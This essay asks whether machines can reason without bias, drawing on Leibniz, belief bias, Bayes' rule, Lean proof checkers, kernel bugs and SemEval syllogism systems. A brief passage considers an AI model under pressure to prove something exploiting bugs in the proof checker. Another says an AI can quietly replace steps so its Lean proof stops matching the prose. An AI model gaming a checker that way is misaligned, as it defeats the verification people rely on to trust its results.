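# Can artificial reasoners be restricted to valid inference and freed of human cognitive biases?

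## What would it mean for a machine to reason without bias?

Reasoning is drawing conclusions from premises or evidence. People make systematic mistakes when they reason. For example, they accept bad arguments for conclusions they already believe, and they overlook how rare a disease is when they read a test result. For centuries some philosophers, and later some computer scientists, have hoped that a machine could avoid these mistakes by following only correct rules. Whether that hope is realistic depends partly on what "without bias" means. The phrase has several meanings, and a system can satisfy one without satisfying the others.

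The German philosopher and mathematician Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz gave the hope its best-known form in *The True Method*, a draft of about 1677 that Lloyd Strickland translated for a 2021 collection. Leibniz thought only mathematicians had mastered the art of demonstration because anyone can easily test a mathematical result with ink and paper. His example, 1677 × 365 = 612,105, can be checked by "casting out nines" rather than by laying out 365 heaps of 1,677 stones. The checker adds up the digits of each number until a single digit remains, multiplies the two digits, and sees whether the product reduces to the same digit as the answer. Here 3 × 5 = 15, which reduces to 6, and 612,105 also reduces to 6. (The test is not perfect, since an answer that is wrong by a multiple of nine also passes.) The check uses only the written characters. Leibniz concluded that if people had characters that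 expressed all their thoughts as exactly as numerals express numbers, they could settle disputes in metaphysics or medicine the same way. He would reply "Let us calculate, Sir" to anyone who doubted a result.

The characters had to support reasoning as well as stand for ideas. As Couturat explains in *The Logic of Leibniz* (English translation 2012), Leibniz ranked the symbols of chemists below those of algebra because a person can reason with algebraic symbols just by rearranging them according to rules. Leibniz never finished the universal language, but he built parts of the calculus, including an algebra of concepts that, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Leibniz*, is equivalent to the Boolean algebra of sets that logicians use today. He was also more careful about the project's limits than his slogan suggests. The calculus would produce only what reasoning can extract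 from the given facts, and where the facts were too few for certainty, it would produce the most probable conclusion.

A modern version of the hope starts from psychology's catalogue of human error. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, listed "human handicaps" that a mind running on a computer might lack, and sorted them into three groups:

- Biases from limited computation or false assumptions. Asked how much a company will grow in five years, people tend to answer the easier question of how fast it has grown so far.
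- Human-centred biases. People model other minds, including gods and AIs, as if they were human, even when somebody has told them not to.
- Biases from socially motivated thinking. People may hold beliefs because the beliefs win allies, and then make up respectable reasons for them.

Sotala wrote that an artificial general intelligence "might never have the biases in the first place", but made this advantage depend on digital minds being easy to understand and modify, which Sotala treated as an open question. As evidence that limited computation causes some biases, Sotala cited a finding that people with higher general intelligence are less prone to overconfidence and hindsight bias. This correlation among humans is little evidence about a machine with a different design.

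The expectation was still current fourteen years later, when Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, wrote *Can AI do philosophy?*, a 2026 guest essay for the research organisation Forethought. Human intuitions often go wrong because of biases, such as neglecting the scale of a problem too big to picture, and Adelstein thought that superintelligence "presumably" would not show biases "of the standard sorts". The essay offers little argument for this claim, and it contains two reasons for caution. Careful reflection might only make beliefs more consistent with one another, so that a reasoner with wrong starting points stays wrong. And AIs that learn from human data will probably pick up many human intuitions. Adelstein welcomed this, since some of those intuitions are worth having, but AIs could learn the bad ones from the same data.

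### Valid, sound and inductive arguments

An inference is *valid* if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives a simple example: Elizabeth owns either a Honda or a Saturn, she does not own a Honda, therefore she owns a Saturn. A valid inference can have false premises. If all toasters are made of gold, and everything made of gold is a time-travel device, it validly follows that all toasters are time-travel devices.

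A *sound* argument is a valid argument whose premises are also true. The encyclopedia's own specimen shows how much harder this is to certify. It runs: all tigers are mammals; no mammals have scales; therefore no tigers have scales. The argument is valid and the conclusion is true. But pangolins are mammals and have scales, so a premise is false and the argument is not sound after all. Nothing in the form of the argument gives this away; somebody has to know about pangolins. (With "feathers" in place of "scales" it is sound.)

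Most everyday and scientific reasoning is neither of these. In an *inductive* inference, the premises make the conclusion likely without guaranteeing it. For example, most Greeks eat olives and Socrates is a Greek, so Socrates probably eats olives. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deductive and Inductive Arguments* finds problems with every common way of sorting arguments into two exclusive kinds, but one can still ask whether any given argument's premises guarantee its conclusion or only support it.

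People find it hard to judge validity separately from truth. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, tested this with pairs of arguments like the following. Both arguments start from the premises that no addictive things are inexpensive and that some cigarettes are inexpensive.

- Therefore, some cigarettes are not addictive. This is valid, because the inexpensive cigarettes cannot be among the addictive things. Most people find it unbelievable.
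- Therefore, some addictive things are not cigarettes. This is invalid, though everybody knows it to be true. The premises would still hold in a world where the only addictive things were expensive cigarettes, and there the conclusion would be false.

The experimenters gave each of 24 undergraduates four such problems, set in short prose passages on topics from police dogs to millionaires. They told the students to assume that everything in the passage was true and to answer "yes" only if the conclusion necessarily followed.

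| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Valid argument | 92% accepted | 46% accepted |
| Invalid argument | 92% accepted | 8% accepted |

The students accepted believable conclusions equally often whether or not the argument was valid. Validity did affect their answers considerably when the conclusion was unbelievable, so they were not simply ignoring the logic. Psychologists call this pattern *belief bias*, or the content effect.

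Calling it a bias presupposes a *norm of reasoning*, a standard for whether a belief or a step in thought is correct. Here the norm was the instruction to accept only what necessarily follows. A *cognitive bias* is a systematic departure of judgment from a stated norm. The norm needs to be stated because, if the experimenters had asked which conclusions were true, the students would have been right to use what they knew about cigarettes.

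### Degrees of belief and Bayes' rule

For inductive inference the usual norm comes from probability theory. A reasoner's degrees of belief are *coherent* if they obey the axioms of probability; someone who is 70% confident of rain tomorrow and 50% confident of no rain is incoherent. The *prior* is the probability the reasoner assigns to a hypothesis H before seeing the evidence in question, E. Bayes' rule gives the probability of H once E is in:

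P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) ÷ [P(E given H) × P(H) + P(E given not-H) × P(not-H)]

*Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?*, a paper about how people interpret medical tests, applies the rule to a mammogram. Suppose 1% of women have breast cancer, and the test detects 90% of cancers but gives a positive result for 9% of women without cancer. What is the probability that a woman with a positive result has cancer?

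0.01 × 0.9 ÷ (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.09) = 0.009 ÷ 0.0981 ≈ 9%

The result is easier to see by counting people. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 9 of those test positive. Of the other 990, about 89 also test positive. So only 9 of the roughly 98 women who test positive have cancer. *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians* reviews findings by Hoffrage and Gigerenzer, who gave clinicians problems of this kind. The clinicians were right only 10% of the time and often gave the test's detection rate as the answer. This mistake is called base-rate neglect, the base rate here being the 1% of women who have cancer.

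The same arithmetic applies to more sophisticated tests. *AI-Assisted ECG diagnostics* does this calculation for an AI-assisted reading of heart traces that detects 79% of cases of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, and correctly clears 79.5% of people without it. Among 1,000 fifty-year-olds, of whom 5 have the condition, 208 would test positive and only 4 of them would have it.

Bayes' rule requires a prior but does not determine which prior is right. If the same woman's doctor starts from a prior of 10%, the same test and formula yield about 53%.

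### Cognitive bias, inductive bias and prejudice

The word "bias" has two other common meanings, and confusing them with cognitive bias makes the question in the heading seem trivial or hopeless.

One sense of "bias" comes from machine learning. Any finite set of observations fits many generalisations, and a learner's *inductive bias* is whatever makes it prefer one of them to the others. Gordon and desJardins take this usage from a 1980 paper by the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. Given the sequence 1, 2, 3, 4, most people expect 5, but the formula n + (n−1)(n−2)(n−3)(n−4) produces the same four numbers and then 29. Both continuations fit the data, so the preference for 5 must come from something other than the data. Human vision has a similar preference, as the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson (2024) explains in *Varieties of Bias*. It interprets shading as if light came from above, which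 works well under the sun but would fail for a deep-sea creature whose light came from below. In Johnson's slogan, "bias exists anywhere induction does". A machine with no inductive bias could not learn anything beyond the observations it already had, so it would not be an ideal reasoner.

The other use is social prejudice, the unfair treatment of people as members of a group. Johnson imagines three evaluators who reject a woman's application to study mathematics. The first openly believes that women are worse at abstract thought. The second professes equality but finds, without a defensible reason, that she seems unsuitable. The third is a program trained on the records of past successful students, most of them men. All three infer "unsuitable" from "woman". On Johnson's account, this inference has the same structure as the visual system's inference from shading to depth, since both are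 guesses that use an assumed regularity to go beyond the evidence. The inference about the applicant must be objectionable because it violates a norm, which may be moral as well as factual. So prejudice can overlap with cognitive bias, but a machine could pass every test of logic and probability and still treat people unfairly.

Philosophers disagree about how to define "bias". Thomas Kelly, in a 2022 book that Johnson discusses, defines it as a systematic departure from a genuine norm, which is close to the definition of cognitive bias above. A reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objected that someone who makes the same logical mistake every time is merely mistaken, and that ordinary speakers would not call them biased. Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, argues against giving the word a separate, non-pejorative sense. The reviewer is probably right about ordinary usage, but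 psychologists count systematic errors of logic as biases, and the hope for an unbiased machine has always included eliminating them.

### Three readings of the question

With these terms in place, "Can a machine reason without bias?" can mean at least three things.

On the *deductive reading* of "without bias", every step the machine takes must be a valid inference. On the *probabilistic reading*, its degrees of belief must all be coherent and well supported by evidence. On the *human-error reading*, it must make none of the mistakes typical of people. Leibniz wanted the first kind of reasoning and, where facts were lacking, something like the second. Sotala and Adelstein were mostly talking about the third.

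A reasoner can easily satisfy one of these readings and fail another. A program that derives "all toasters are time-travel devices" from the premises about gold satisfies the deductive reading, but if it believes the result, it fails the probabilistic one badly. A reasoner that thinks Socrates probably eats olives may have excellent grounds, but it fails the deductive reading because its conclusion could be false while all its premises are true. A reasoner can also be coherent when the evidence doesn't support its beliefs. The doctor who starts from 10% in a population where 1% of women have cancer is coherent, but ends up with an estimate almost six times too high.

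If reasoning without bias means only avoiding human errors, a machine could meet that standard and still reason worse than people do, because it can make mistakes that no person would. A program that answers "valid" to every argument has no belief bias, since the content of the conclusion never affects its answer. On the four types of problem that Evans and colleagues used, it would be right half the time, while their students, who did show belief bias, were right about 60% of the time.

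Valid inference also does not guarantee freedom from human failings. A program might produce only valid proofs but search only for proofs of claims that its owner would like to be true. Its collection of proofs would then show the one-sidedness that Sotala classified under socially motivated thinking.

Some researchers would not reserve the word "valid" for the deductive reading. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, argues in the teaching notes *Rationality and Validity* that different kinds of system need different standards. A system with limited time and memory that must handle unforeseen questions cannot restrict itself to infallible conclusions, so Wang proposes that a valid conclusion for such a system is one that the available evidence supports. This standard is sensible for a finite machine, but it belongs under the probabilistic reading. Calling it validity would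 hide the difference between a conclusion that must be true and one that is probably true.

### Three kinds of engineered reasoner

Engineers have built systems that roughly match these ambitions. A *proof checker*, for example, is a program that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. It fits the deductive reading, but somebody must first translate the claim from ordinary language into a formal one.

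A *probabilistic reasoner* stores degrees of belief as numbers and revises them by Bayes' rule or an approximation to it. It meets the probabilistic reading of "without bias" if its designers give it a reasonable prior and a reasonable model of how the evidence arises.

A *language model* is a neural network trained to predict text, and usually trained further to answer questions and act. A *reasoning model* is a language model also trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. None of this training forces the model's steps to be valid or its degrees of belief to be coherent.

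Language models are also the systems for which the human-error reading is hardest to take for granted. In 2012 Sotala described a general AI as something that designers might build on computer-science principles, with little or no resemblance to the human psyche. A language model, by contrast, learns from an enormous quantity of text written by people who had human biases.

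## Can a machine be held to valid deductive steps?

A machine can be held to valid deductive steps if the argument is in a formal language. A proof checker applies the same fixed rules to every proof, whether it came from a mathematician, a brute-force search or a language model that is often wrong. In November 2026 a mathematician working with a language model proved the Riemann hypothesis with a proof checker. But the checker guarantees less than people tend to assume, and much of the guarantee no longer applies when an argument starts out in English.

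### How a kernel enforces the rules

Most of the code in a proof checker can contain mistakes without causing it to accept a false theorem. The exception is the *kernel*, a small program that applies the rules of logic. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, traces one version of this design to the computer scientist Robin Milner, who created the programming language ML to support it about fifty years ago. ML lets a programmer define a data type whose values only one part of the program can create. In a proof checker, the type is "theorem" and that part is the kernel, which has a function for each rule of inference. The rest of the program can search for proofs by any method, but it can only get a theorem by calling those functions.

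A toy kernel needs just three rules:

- *Assume.* For any statement P, create the theorem P, and record that it depends on assuming P.
- *Apply.* From "if P, then Q" and P, create Q.
- *Discharge.* From a theorem Q that depends on assuming P, create "if P, then Q", and drop P from the assumptions.

These rules are enough for the core of the cigarette argument that Evans and colleagues gave their students. Its premises were that no addictive things are inexpensive and that some cigarettes are inexpensive. For one of the inexpensive cigarettes, A stands for "it is addictive" and I for "it is inexpensive". "Not I" is shorthand for "if I, then False", where False is a statement that is never true.

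| Step | Rule | Theorem created | Depends on assumptions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Assume (first premise) | if A, then not I | 1 |
| 2 | Assume (second premise) | I | 2 |
| 3 | Assume (for the sake of argument) | A | 3 |
| 4 | Apply, using 1 and 3 | not I | 1, 3 |
| 5 | Apply, using 4 and 2 | False | 1, 2, 3 |
| 6 | Discharge assumption 3 | not A | 1, 2 |

So the cigarette is not addictive, given the two premises. (A real kernel also has rules for "all" and "some", which it would need to get from the premises to this one cigarette and back to "some cigarettes are not addictive".)

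Suppose somebody argues that an expensive watch must be addictive because addictive things are never inexpensive and the watch isn't inexpensive. Here A stands for "the watch is addictive" and I for "the watch is inexpensive". To try to derive A, this person calls Apply with "if A, then not I" and "not I". Apply compares its second input, "not I", with the "if" part of its first, "A". They don't match, so it stops with an error and creates no theorem. A kernel has no belief bias because it compares only symbols, so the result would be the same even if everybody believed A.

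Lean, the proof checker behind the results below, uses a variant of this design. It writes out the whole proof as data, which its kernel then checks, and kernels written by other people can check the same data. Lean's creator describes everything outside the kernel, including the component that turns a user's typing into formal statements, as "untrusted by design" (de Moura (2026), *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*).

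### Two enormous proofs

The Riemann hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof that he had found with Claude, Anthropic's language model. The proof was a Lean program of about 17 million lines in 175,187 files, far too long for anyone to read and judge in the usual way. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project that wrote such a statement before there was a proof.

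The communities used two separate tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem matched Mathlib's statement exactly. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several kernels by different programmers then checked an exported copy of the proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that one of these kernels, nanoda, checked the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems that the result depends on and found no errors. A separate nanoda run took less than half an hour (Sutherland, 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

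None of this required Claude to be reliable, and language models do make mistakes in mathematics. When OpenAI released 722 AI-generated papers in October 2026, about 45% of them came with Lean code. Three of the papers without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics. Lean's kernel would have rejected the incorrect step. In a Lean proof, a model's wrong guesses use computing time but do not affect the finished theorem.

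The checks also certified the proof before people understood it. Rubinstein's guide for human readers, still a draft on 22 November, runs to 265 pages. It reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove outright, and relies on the Lean code for some of what it needs. Rubinstein's checks also confirmed a shorter proof, of about 76,000 lines, that appeared on 25 November.

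The other case started from a proof that humans had already written. In mathematics, a group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Doing one after another gives a member of the collection, and each can be undone by some member. The finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and a theorem classifies them into 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which covers roughly 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to produce a Lean version of 43.1 million lines.

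The translation turned up errors in the published arguments. Most were small, such as typing mistakes, wrong entries in tables and conditions that authors forgot to state. But Axiom also lists 34 noteworthy departures from the published record. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key step in the classification. Cook (2026) writes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem is true but its published proof was wrong. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues proved it a different way in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

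So expert readers had accepted an invalid argument for a true conclusion. The cause may not have been belief bias, since people can miss errors in a 15,000-page proof for many other reasons. But a kernel rules out this kind of mistake because it checks every step, including those that look right.

### What the guarantee leaves out

A kernel shows that a theorem follows from the axioms, but not that the axioms are true. For this reason people who check a Lean proof ask Lean to list the axioms it uses. Sutherland found three for the Riemann proof, all standard in Lean:

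- *propext* treats two statements as equal if each implies the other.
- *Classical.choice* picks a member from any collection known to be non-empty.
- *Quot.sound* makes related objects equal when a mathematician groups them together, as when 1/2 and 2/4 become the same fraction.

Few mathematicians object to these, but a minority reject the second because it lets them prove that something exists without showing how to find it.

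**A formal statement may not mean what its author intended.** Xena gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. In Lean, the natural numbers include 0. Setting a, b and c to 0 and n to 3 gives 0 + 0 = 0, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed *statement*, because Lean checks only that the symbols fit together.

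People would notice this slip when nobody could prove the theorem. A slip that makes the statement too easy to prove is worse. Suppose the author means to fix the problem by requiring a to be greater than 0, but types "a < 0" by mistake. No natural number is below 0, so the statement never applies to anything and is vacuously true. The kernel would accept a two-line proof, and a careless reader might take it for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

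Experts can usually spot such errors in a short statement, but the formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked carefully that the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups were right, and considers the existence of the proof by far the best evidence that the statement is correct. This is partly right, because if a definition described the wrong group, the theorem's list of groups would probably be missing a real one, and the theorem would be false and unprovable. The argument is weaker for a definition that is too generous, because adding extra groups to the list makes the theorem easier to prove.

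Sometimes the theorem stated in the Lean code is fine but isn't the paper's main result. Xena counts around 38 such cases among the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, though OpenAI never said that the code stated the main result in those cases. For example, the Lean code for a paper on Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, has one of the paper's corollaries as its main theorem.

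The written proof can also differ from the formal one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *NAVIER–STOKES LOST IN TRANSLATION*, found that the Lean proof of OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, does not correspond to the proof in prose. An AI told to produce something that compiles can repair or replace a bad step. The paper also proves that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem. That problem is to predict whether any given program will ever stop, and no computer can solve it.

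That general result is about the worst case, and people resolve ordinary ambiguities all the time. The more useful, practical warning is that a Lean proof shows the theorem is true if the formal statement is right, but doesn't show that the argument in the accompanying paper is any good.

**The checker may have bugs.** A set of rules is a *sound proof system* if it derives only what follows validly from its axioms. A program can still apply sound rules incorrectly, and AI models have become good at finding these errors. Two such bugs in Lean's kernel became known in July 2026. Patrick Hulin found the first with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, according to Lean's release notes (2026).

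The second bug let Lean accept an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture that Ramana Kumar had produced with AI assistance and published on 25 July. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. As de Moura explains, Lean's kernel dropped certain unused parts of a definition before checking them. A nonsensical expression in one of those parts could therefore go unchecked, and a proof could use it to derive False. Every statement follows from False, including the negation of the Collatz conjecture. The developers had a fix ready one hour after receiving the bug report.

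Nanoda also accepted the disproof. Kumar had used a week-old copy with a different bug, and the fake proof happened to exploit both that bug and the one in Lean's kernel. Paulson took this as a reason to doubt the value of second checkers, and knew of no case in which one had caught an error that a kernel had missed. De Moura disagreed, because fooling both programs took two unrelated bugs. A security-focused AI at OpenAI then found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them, which strengthened De Moura's case.

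A checker can also mislead people while its kernel works correctly. Ilunga (2026), in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, showed Lean displaying check marks next to a meaningless few-line proof because of a bug in a function that cuts up text. The bug was still in version 4.33.1, which Sutherland used to compile the Riemann proof. This casts little doubt on that proof, because nanoda, a separate program written in a different programming language, checked an exported copy.

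Lean's developers have since tried to rule out kernel mistakes altogether. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a new kernel, con-leche. Under heavy human supervision, Claude wrote both the kernel and a proof that it will never accept a proof of False. The proof assumes that set theory is consistent, since a system generally can't prove its own soundness. It also doesn't cover bugs in the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program, so the developers made a second version in another language.

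A model under pressure to produce a proof might instead look for bugs in the proof checker. When writing *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) had not yet seen an AI agent try this in Lean without being explicitly asked to. That is reassuring about the agents so far, but the purpose of a checker is to catch invalid proofs without relying on the prover's good behaviour.

**Somebody has to choose what to prove.** A kernel will accept a million correct but useless theorems as readily as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. De Moura mentions proposals for mathematical libraries of more than a billion lines. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) are sympathetic to the goal in their title but worry about calls to reach it as fast as possible. They think rushing would more likely do lasting damage than merely waste resources.

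### Checking arguments in ordinary language

Mathematicians already write in a fairly precise style. Most arguments that people care about are in looser language, and somebody or something has to translate them before a kernel or any other logical program can help. A 2026 competition tested how well this works on very simple arguments. It was Task 11 of SemEval, a yearly series of contests for language-processing systems, and it asked systems to judge syllogisms by their form alone. (A syllogism has two premises and a conclusion, usually about "all", "some" or "no" members of some category.)

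*HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Shaikh, Naqi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "All birds can swim; eagles are birds; so eagles can swim", which is valid but implausible. Plausibility tends to sway unaided language models on such arguments, as it does people.

The obvious remedy is to let the model translate and let something else judge. Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026), in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, built a system of this kind around Qwen3 4B, a small language model. For the eagles, it would work roughly like this:

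1. The model translates each sentence separately into logical notation. "All birds can swim" becomes "for every x, if bird(x), then swims(x)".
2. Fixed rules rewrite the notation into the format of Prover9, an automatic theorem prover.
3. Prover9 looks for a proof of the conclusion from the premises. If it finds one, the system answers "valid".

Prover9 would give the same answer if "bird" and "swims" were meaningless strings. On the data that Kartáč and colleagues used for development, the full system was right 95.8% of the time, compared with 84.2% for the same model judging the arguments by itself. When the model was given the translated formulas and had to do the deduction in place of Prover9, accuracy fell to 79.2%, so deduction was harder than translation for a model of this size.

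The contest scored systems on accuracy and on the *content effect*. To compute it, the organisers took the gap in accuracy between valid and invalid arguments and the gap between plausible and implausible ones, balanced each for the other factor, and averaged the two. The score was

score = accuracy ÷ (1 + ln(1 + content effect))

where ln is the natural logarithm and both quantities are in percentage points. A perfect system gets 100. The formula is very harsh just below that. One of the systems that Shaikh and colleagues tried had an accuracy of 99.48%, which is what one wrong answer in 192 gives, and a content effect of 1.04. Its score was 99.48 ÷ (1 + ln 2.04), or about 58.

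Kartáč and colleagues argue that the score mostly amplifies luck at this level. An unbiased system that makes random errors 2% of the time would still show a content effect of about 2.3 on a test this small and get less than half the perfect score. By their calculation, only four entries in the main English contest had a content effect that chance couldn't explain.

Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues (2026), in *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, made the cleanest comparison, because they used one strong model, Gemini 3 Flash, in both ways. On its own it judged the arguments directly. In the combined system, it rewrote each argument in a standard form such as "All B are A. All C are B. All C are A", and a short program looked the pattern up. There are 256 possible patterns, of which 24 are valid. These are the results on the English test:

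| System | What judges validity | Accuracy | Content effect | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Muhamad and colleagues, model alone | Gemini 3 Flash | 98.43% | 2.13 | 45.74 |
| Muhamad and colleagues, combined system | lookup in a fixed list | 100% | 0 | 100 |
| Kartáč and colleagues | Prover9 | 95.29% | 3.21 | 39.08 |
| Shaikh and colleagues | a trained classifier | 100% | 0 | 100 |

The large increase from 45.74 to 100 comes from fixing only a handful of errors. Strong models had little left to gain from a prover on arguments this simple.

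The last row counts most against the view that a prover is necessary. Without using one, Shaikh and colleagues trained a small neural network on about 23,500 examples, most of them generated by rules that covered all 256 patterns, and it made no mistakes on the test. This is good evidence that the network will get the next syllogism right, but nothing in the network guarantees it, whereas the lookup program always gives a correct answer if the translation is correct. The network's accuracy fell to 89% on the hardest version of the task, which mixed twelve languages and added irrelevant premises.

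### Where translation fails

The guarantee holds only if the translation is accurate, and translation errors can affect valid arguments much more than invalid ones. In *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11*, Akinfaderin and Diallo (2026) had language models extract the structure of each argument and passed it to Z3, a logic program that checks whether the premises could be true while the conclusion is false. If that is impossible, the argument is valid. The system got 97.6% of the invalid arguments right but only 52.2% of the valid ones.

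Z3 wasn't making mistakes. A valid argument is a chain, and almost any translation error breaks it, so Z3 correctly reports that the garbled version is invalid. A garbled invalid argument usually stays invalid, so there the errors do no harm. Some of the errors came from quite ordinary English:

- "There are no humans that are not made of glass" means that all humans are made of glass. The system read it as saying that no humans are.
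- "All penguins belong to the class of birds" produced the category "class of birds", which the program couldn't connect with "birds" in the conclusion.

The system's content effect was 26, much worse than that of the language models it was meant to correct. This score is supposed to detect bias towards plausible conclusions, but here it mainly reflected bad parsing and almost no belief bias. On valid arguments, the system was slightly more accurate with unbelievable conclusions than with believable ones, and the large gap in accuracy was between valid and invalid arguments. Akinfaderin and Diallo got better results by having five language-model classifiers vote and using Z3 only when the vote was three to two. Z3's answer replaced the majority's in 30 cases and was correct in 19.

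Kartáč and colleagues examined their system's 21 errors on the development data and attributed only two to the system itself. In one, the model translated "not composed of computers" as a new category, "noncomputer", which Prover9 could not relate to "computer". Ten other errors were mistakes in the answer key. For example, the key labeled as invalid an argument that all animals are flightless, all birds are animals, and therefore no birds are not flightless.

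The remaining nine were disagreements about how to read the argument. Several had a premise like "It is not true that any flower is a plant", followed by "All roses are flowers" and the conclusion "Some roses are not plants". Kartáč and colleagues read the first sentence as "not every flower is a plant". On that reading the argument is invalid, since the flowers that aren't plants might all be tulips. The contest followed the Aristotelian tradition and read it as "no flower is a plant", which makes the argument valid as long as roses exist. Prover9 can check either version flawlessly, but it can't determine which one the speaker meant.

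## Why does logic not settle what to believe?

Even if the translation is accurate and Prover9 finds that the premises entail the conclusion, someone who believes the premises must still choose whether to accept the conclusion or reject it as absurd and give up a premise. Harman (1984), in *Logic and Reasoning*, built an influential argument on this choice. Logic is about what follows from what, whereas reasoning, according to Harman, is "a procedure for revising one's beliefs", and it removes beliefs as well as adding them.

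Imagine a visitor to a zoo who holds three beliefs:

- No mammals have scales.
- Pangolins are mammals.
- The pangolin in this enclosure has scales.

Any two of these beliefs entail that the third is false. So there are three valid arguments, each against a different belief, and a proof checker would accept all of them. The visitor should probably give up the belief that no mammals have scales, because zoologists have examined pangolins closely and sweeping generalisations about animals often have exceptions. But that reason comes from zoology rather than logic.

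This choice never arises in the toy kernel. Its Apply rule creates new theorems, and the kernel has no rule for withdrawing a premise whose consequences look wrong.

Most consequences of a person's beliefs aren't worth deriving. Steinberger (2019), in *Three ways in which logic might be normative*, gives the example of someone who believes "I am wearing blue socks". It follows that they are wearing blue socks or Elvis Presley was an alien, and endlessly many similar statements follow too. Harman thought it would be irrational for a finite mind to fill its memory with them. Other consequences are worth knowing but very hard to derive. Fermat's Last Theorem follows from the standard axioms of mathematics, but Andrew Wiles didn't prove it until the 1990s. A mathematician in 1950 who accepted the axioms and had no opinion on the theorem was not being irrational.

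Contradictions cause more trouble. In classical logic, the standard kind, a contradiction entails every statement. Logicians call this *explosion*, and it takes only two steps to derive:

1. Elizabeth owns a Honda. (premise)
2. Elizabeth does not own a Honda. (premise)
3. Elizabeth owns a Honda or the Moon is made of cheese. (from 1, because an "or" statement is true if either part is true)
4. The Moon is made of cheese. (from 3 and 2)

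Step 4 has the same form as "Elizabeth owns a Honda or a Saturn; she does not own a Honda; so she owns a Saturn". Nearly everybody has some inconsistent beliefs, so a person who believed everything that followed from their beliefs would believe everything. Harman thought that even the rule "avoid inconsistency" has exceptions. Someone who discovers a contradiction may have no time to work out which belief is at fault, and should then sometimes tolerate the contradiction and keep it isolated from their other beliefs. Harman thought most people should treat philosophical paradoxes this way.

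Harman still felt, "perhaps irrationally", that logic must have some special connection with reasoning, though he thought nobody had yet said what it was. In his 1986 book *Change in View*, he proposed a deliberately weak rule: if your beliefs immediately imply something, that can be a reason to believe it.

### The preface paradox

Sometimes a reasoner should disbelieve a consequence of their beliefs without giving up any of those beliefs. The usual example is the *preface paradox*, which Steinberger traces to a 1965 paper by David Makinson. An author has checked and believes every claim in a book, but admits in the preface that the book surely contains a mistake.

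Suppose there are 100 claims, each 99% likely to be true, and that they are independent, so that a mistake in one makes mistakes in the others no more or less likely. The probability that all of them are true is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times:

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

So there is a 63% chance that the book contains at least one mistake. The chance depends heavily on the number of claims:

| Number of claims | Probability that all are true | Probability of at least one mistake |
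| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 97% | 3% |
| 100 | 37% | 63% |
| 459 | 1% | 99% |

The preface to a book of 459 claims might say that at least one of them is mistaken. The author can be as confident of this as of any particular claim. But the claims together entail that none is mistaken. If the author believes all of them and also the preface, these 460 beliefs cannot all be true, and it is hard to see which one the author should drop.

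The paradox arises because validity preserves truth but not high probability. If all 459 claims are true, the statement joining them with "and" must be true. But when each premise has a small risk of error, those risks can add up in the conclusion. One solution is to replace all-or-nothing belief with degrees of belief, since the numbers in the table don't contradict one another.

### Linking entailment to belief

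Defenders of logic's role in reasoning have looked for a principle that avoids these problems. They call it a *bridge principle* because it connects a fact about entailment with a norm about belief. The crudest version, that you ought to believe whatever your beliefs entail, fails in all the cases above.

The philosopher John MacFarlane classified the principles that might link logic to belief in an unpublished 2004 paper, and Steinberger develops his classification. A principle can state what you ought to believe, what you may believe or merely what you have some reason to believe. It can require a belief or forbid a combination of beliefs. It can cover every entailment or only those the reasoner recognises.

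One of the more promising candidates forbids a combination:

*If some premises entail a conclusion, you ought not to believe all the premises while disbelieving the conclusion.*

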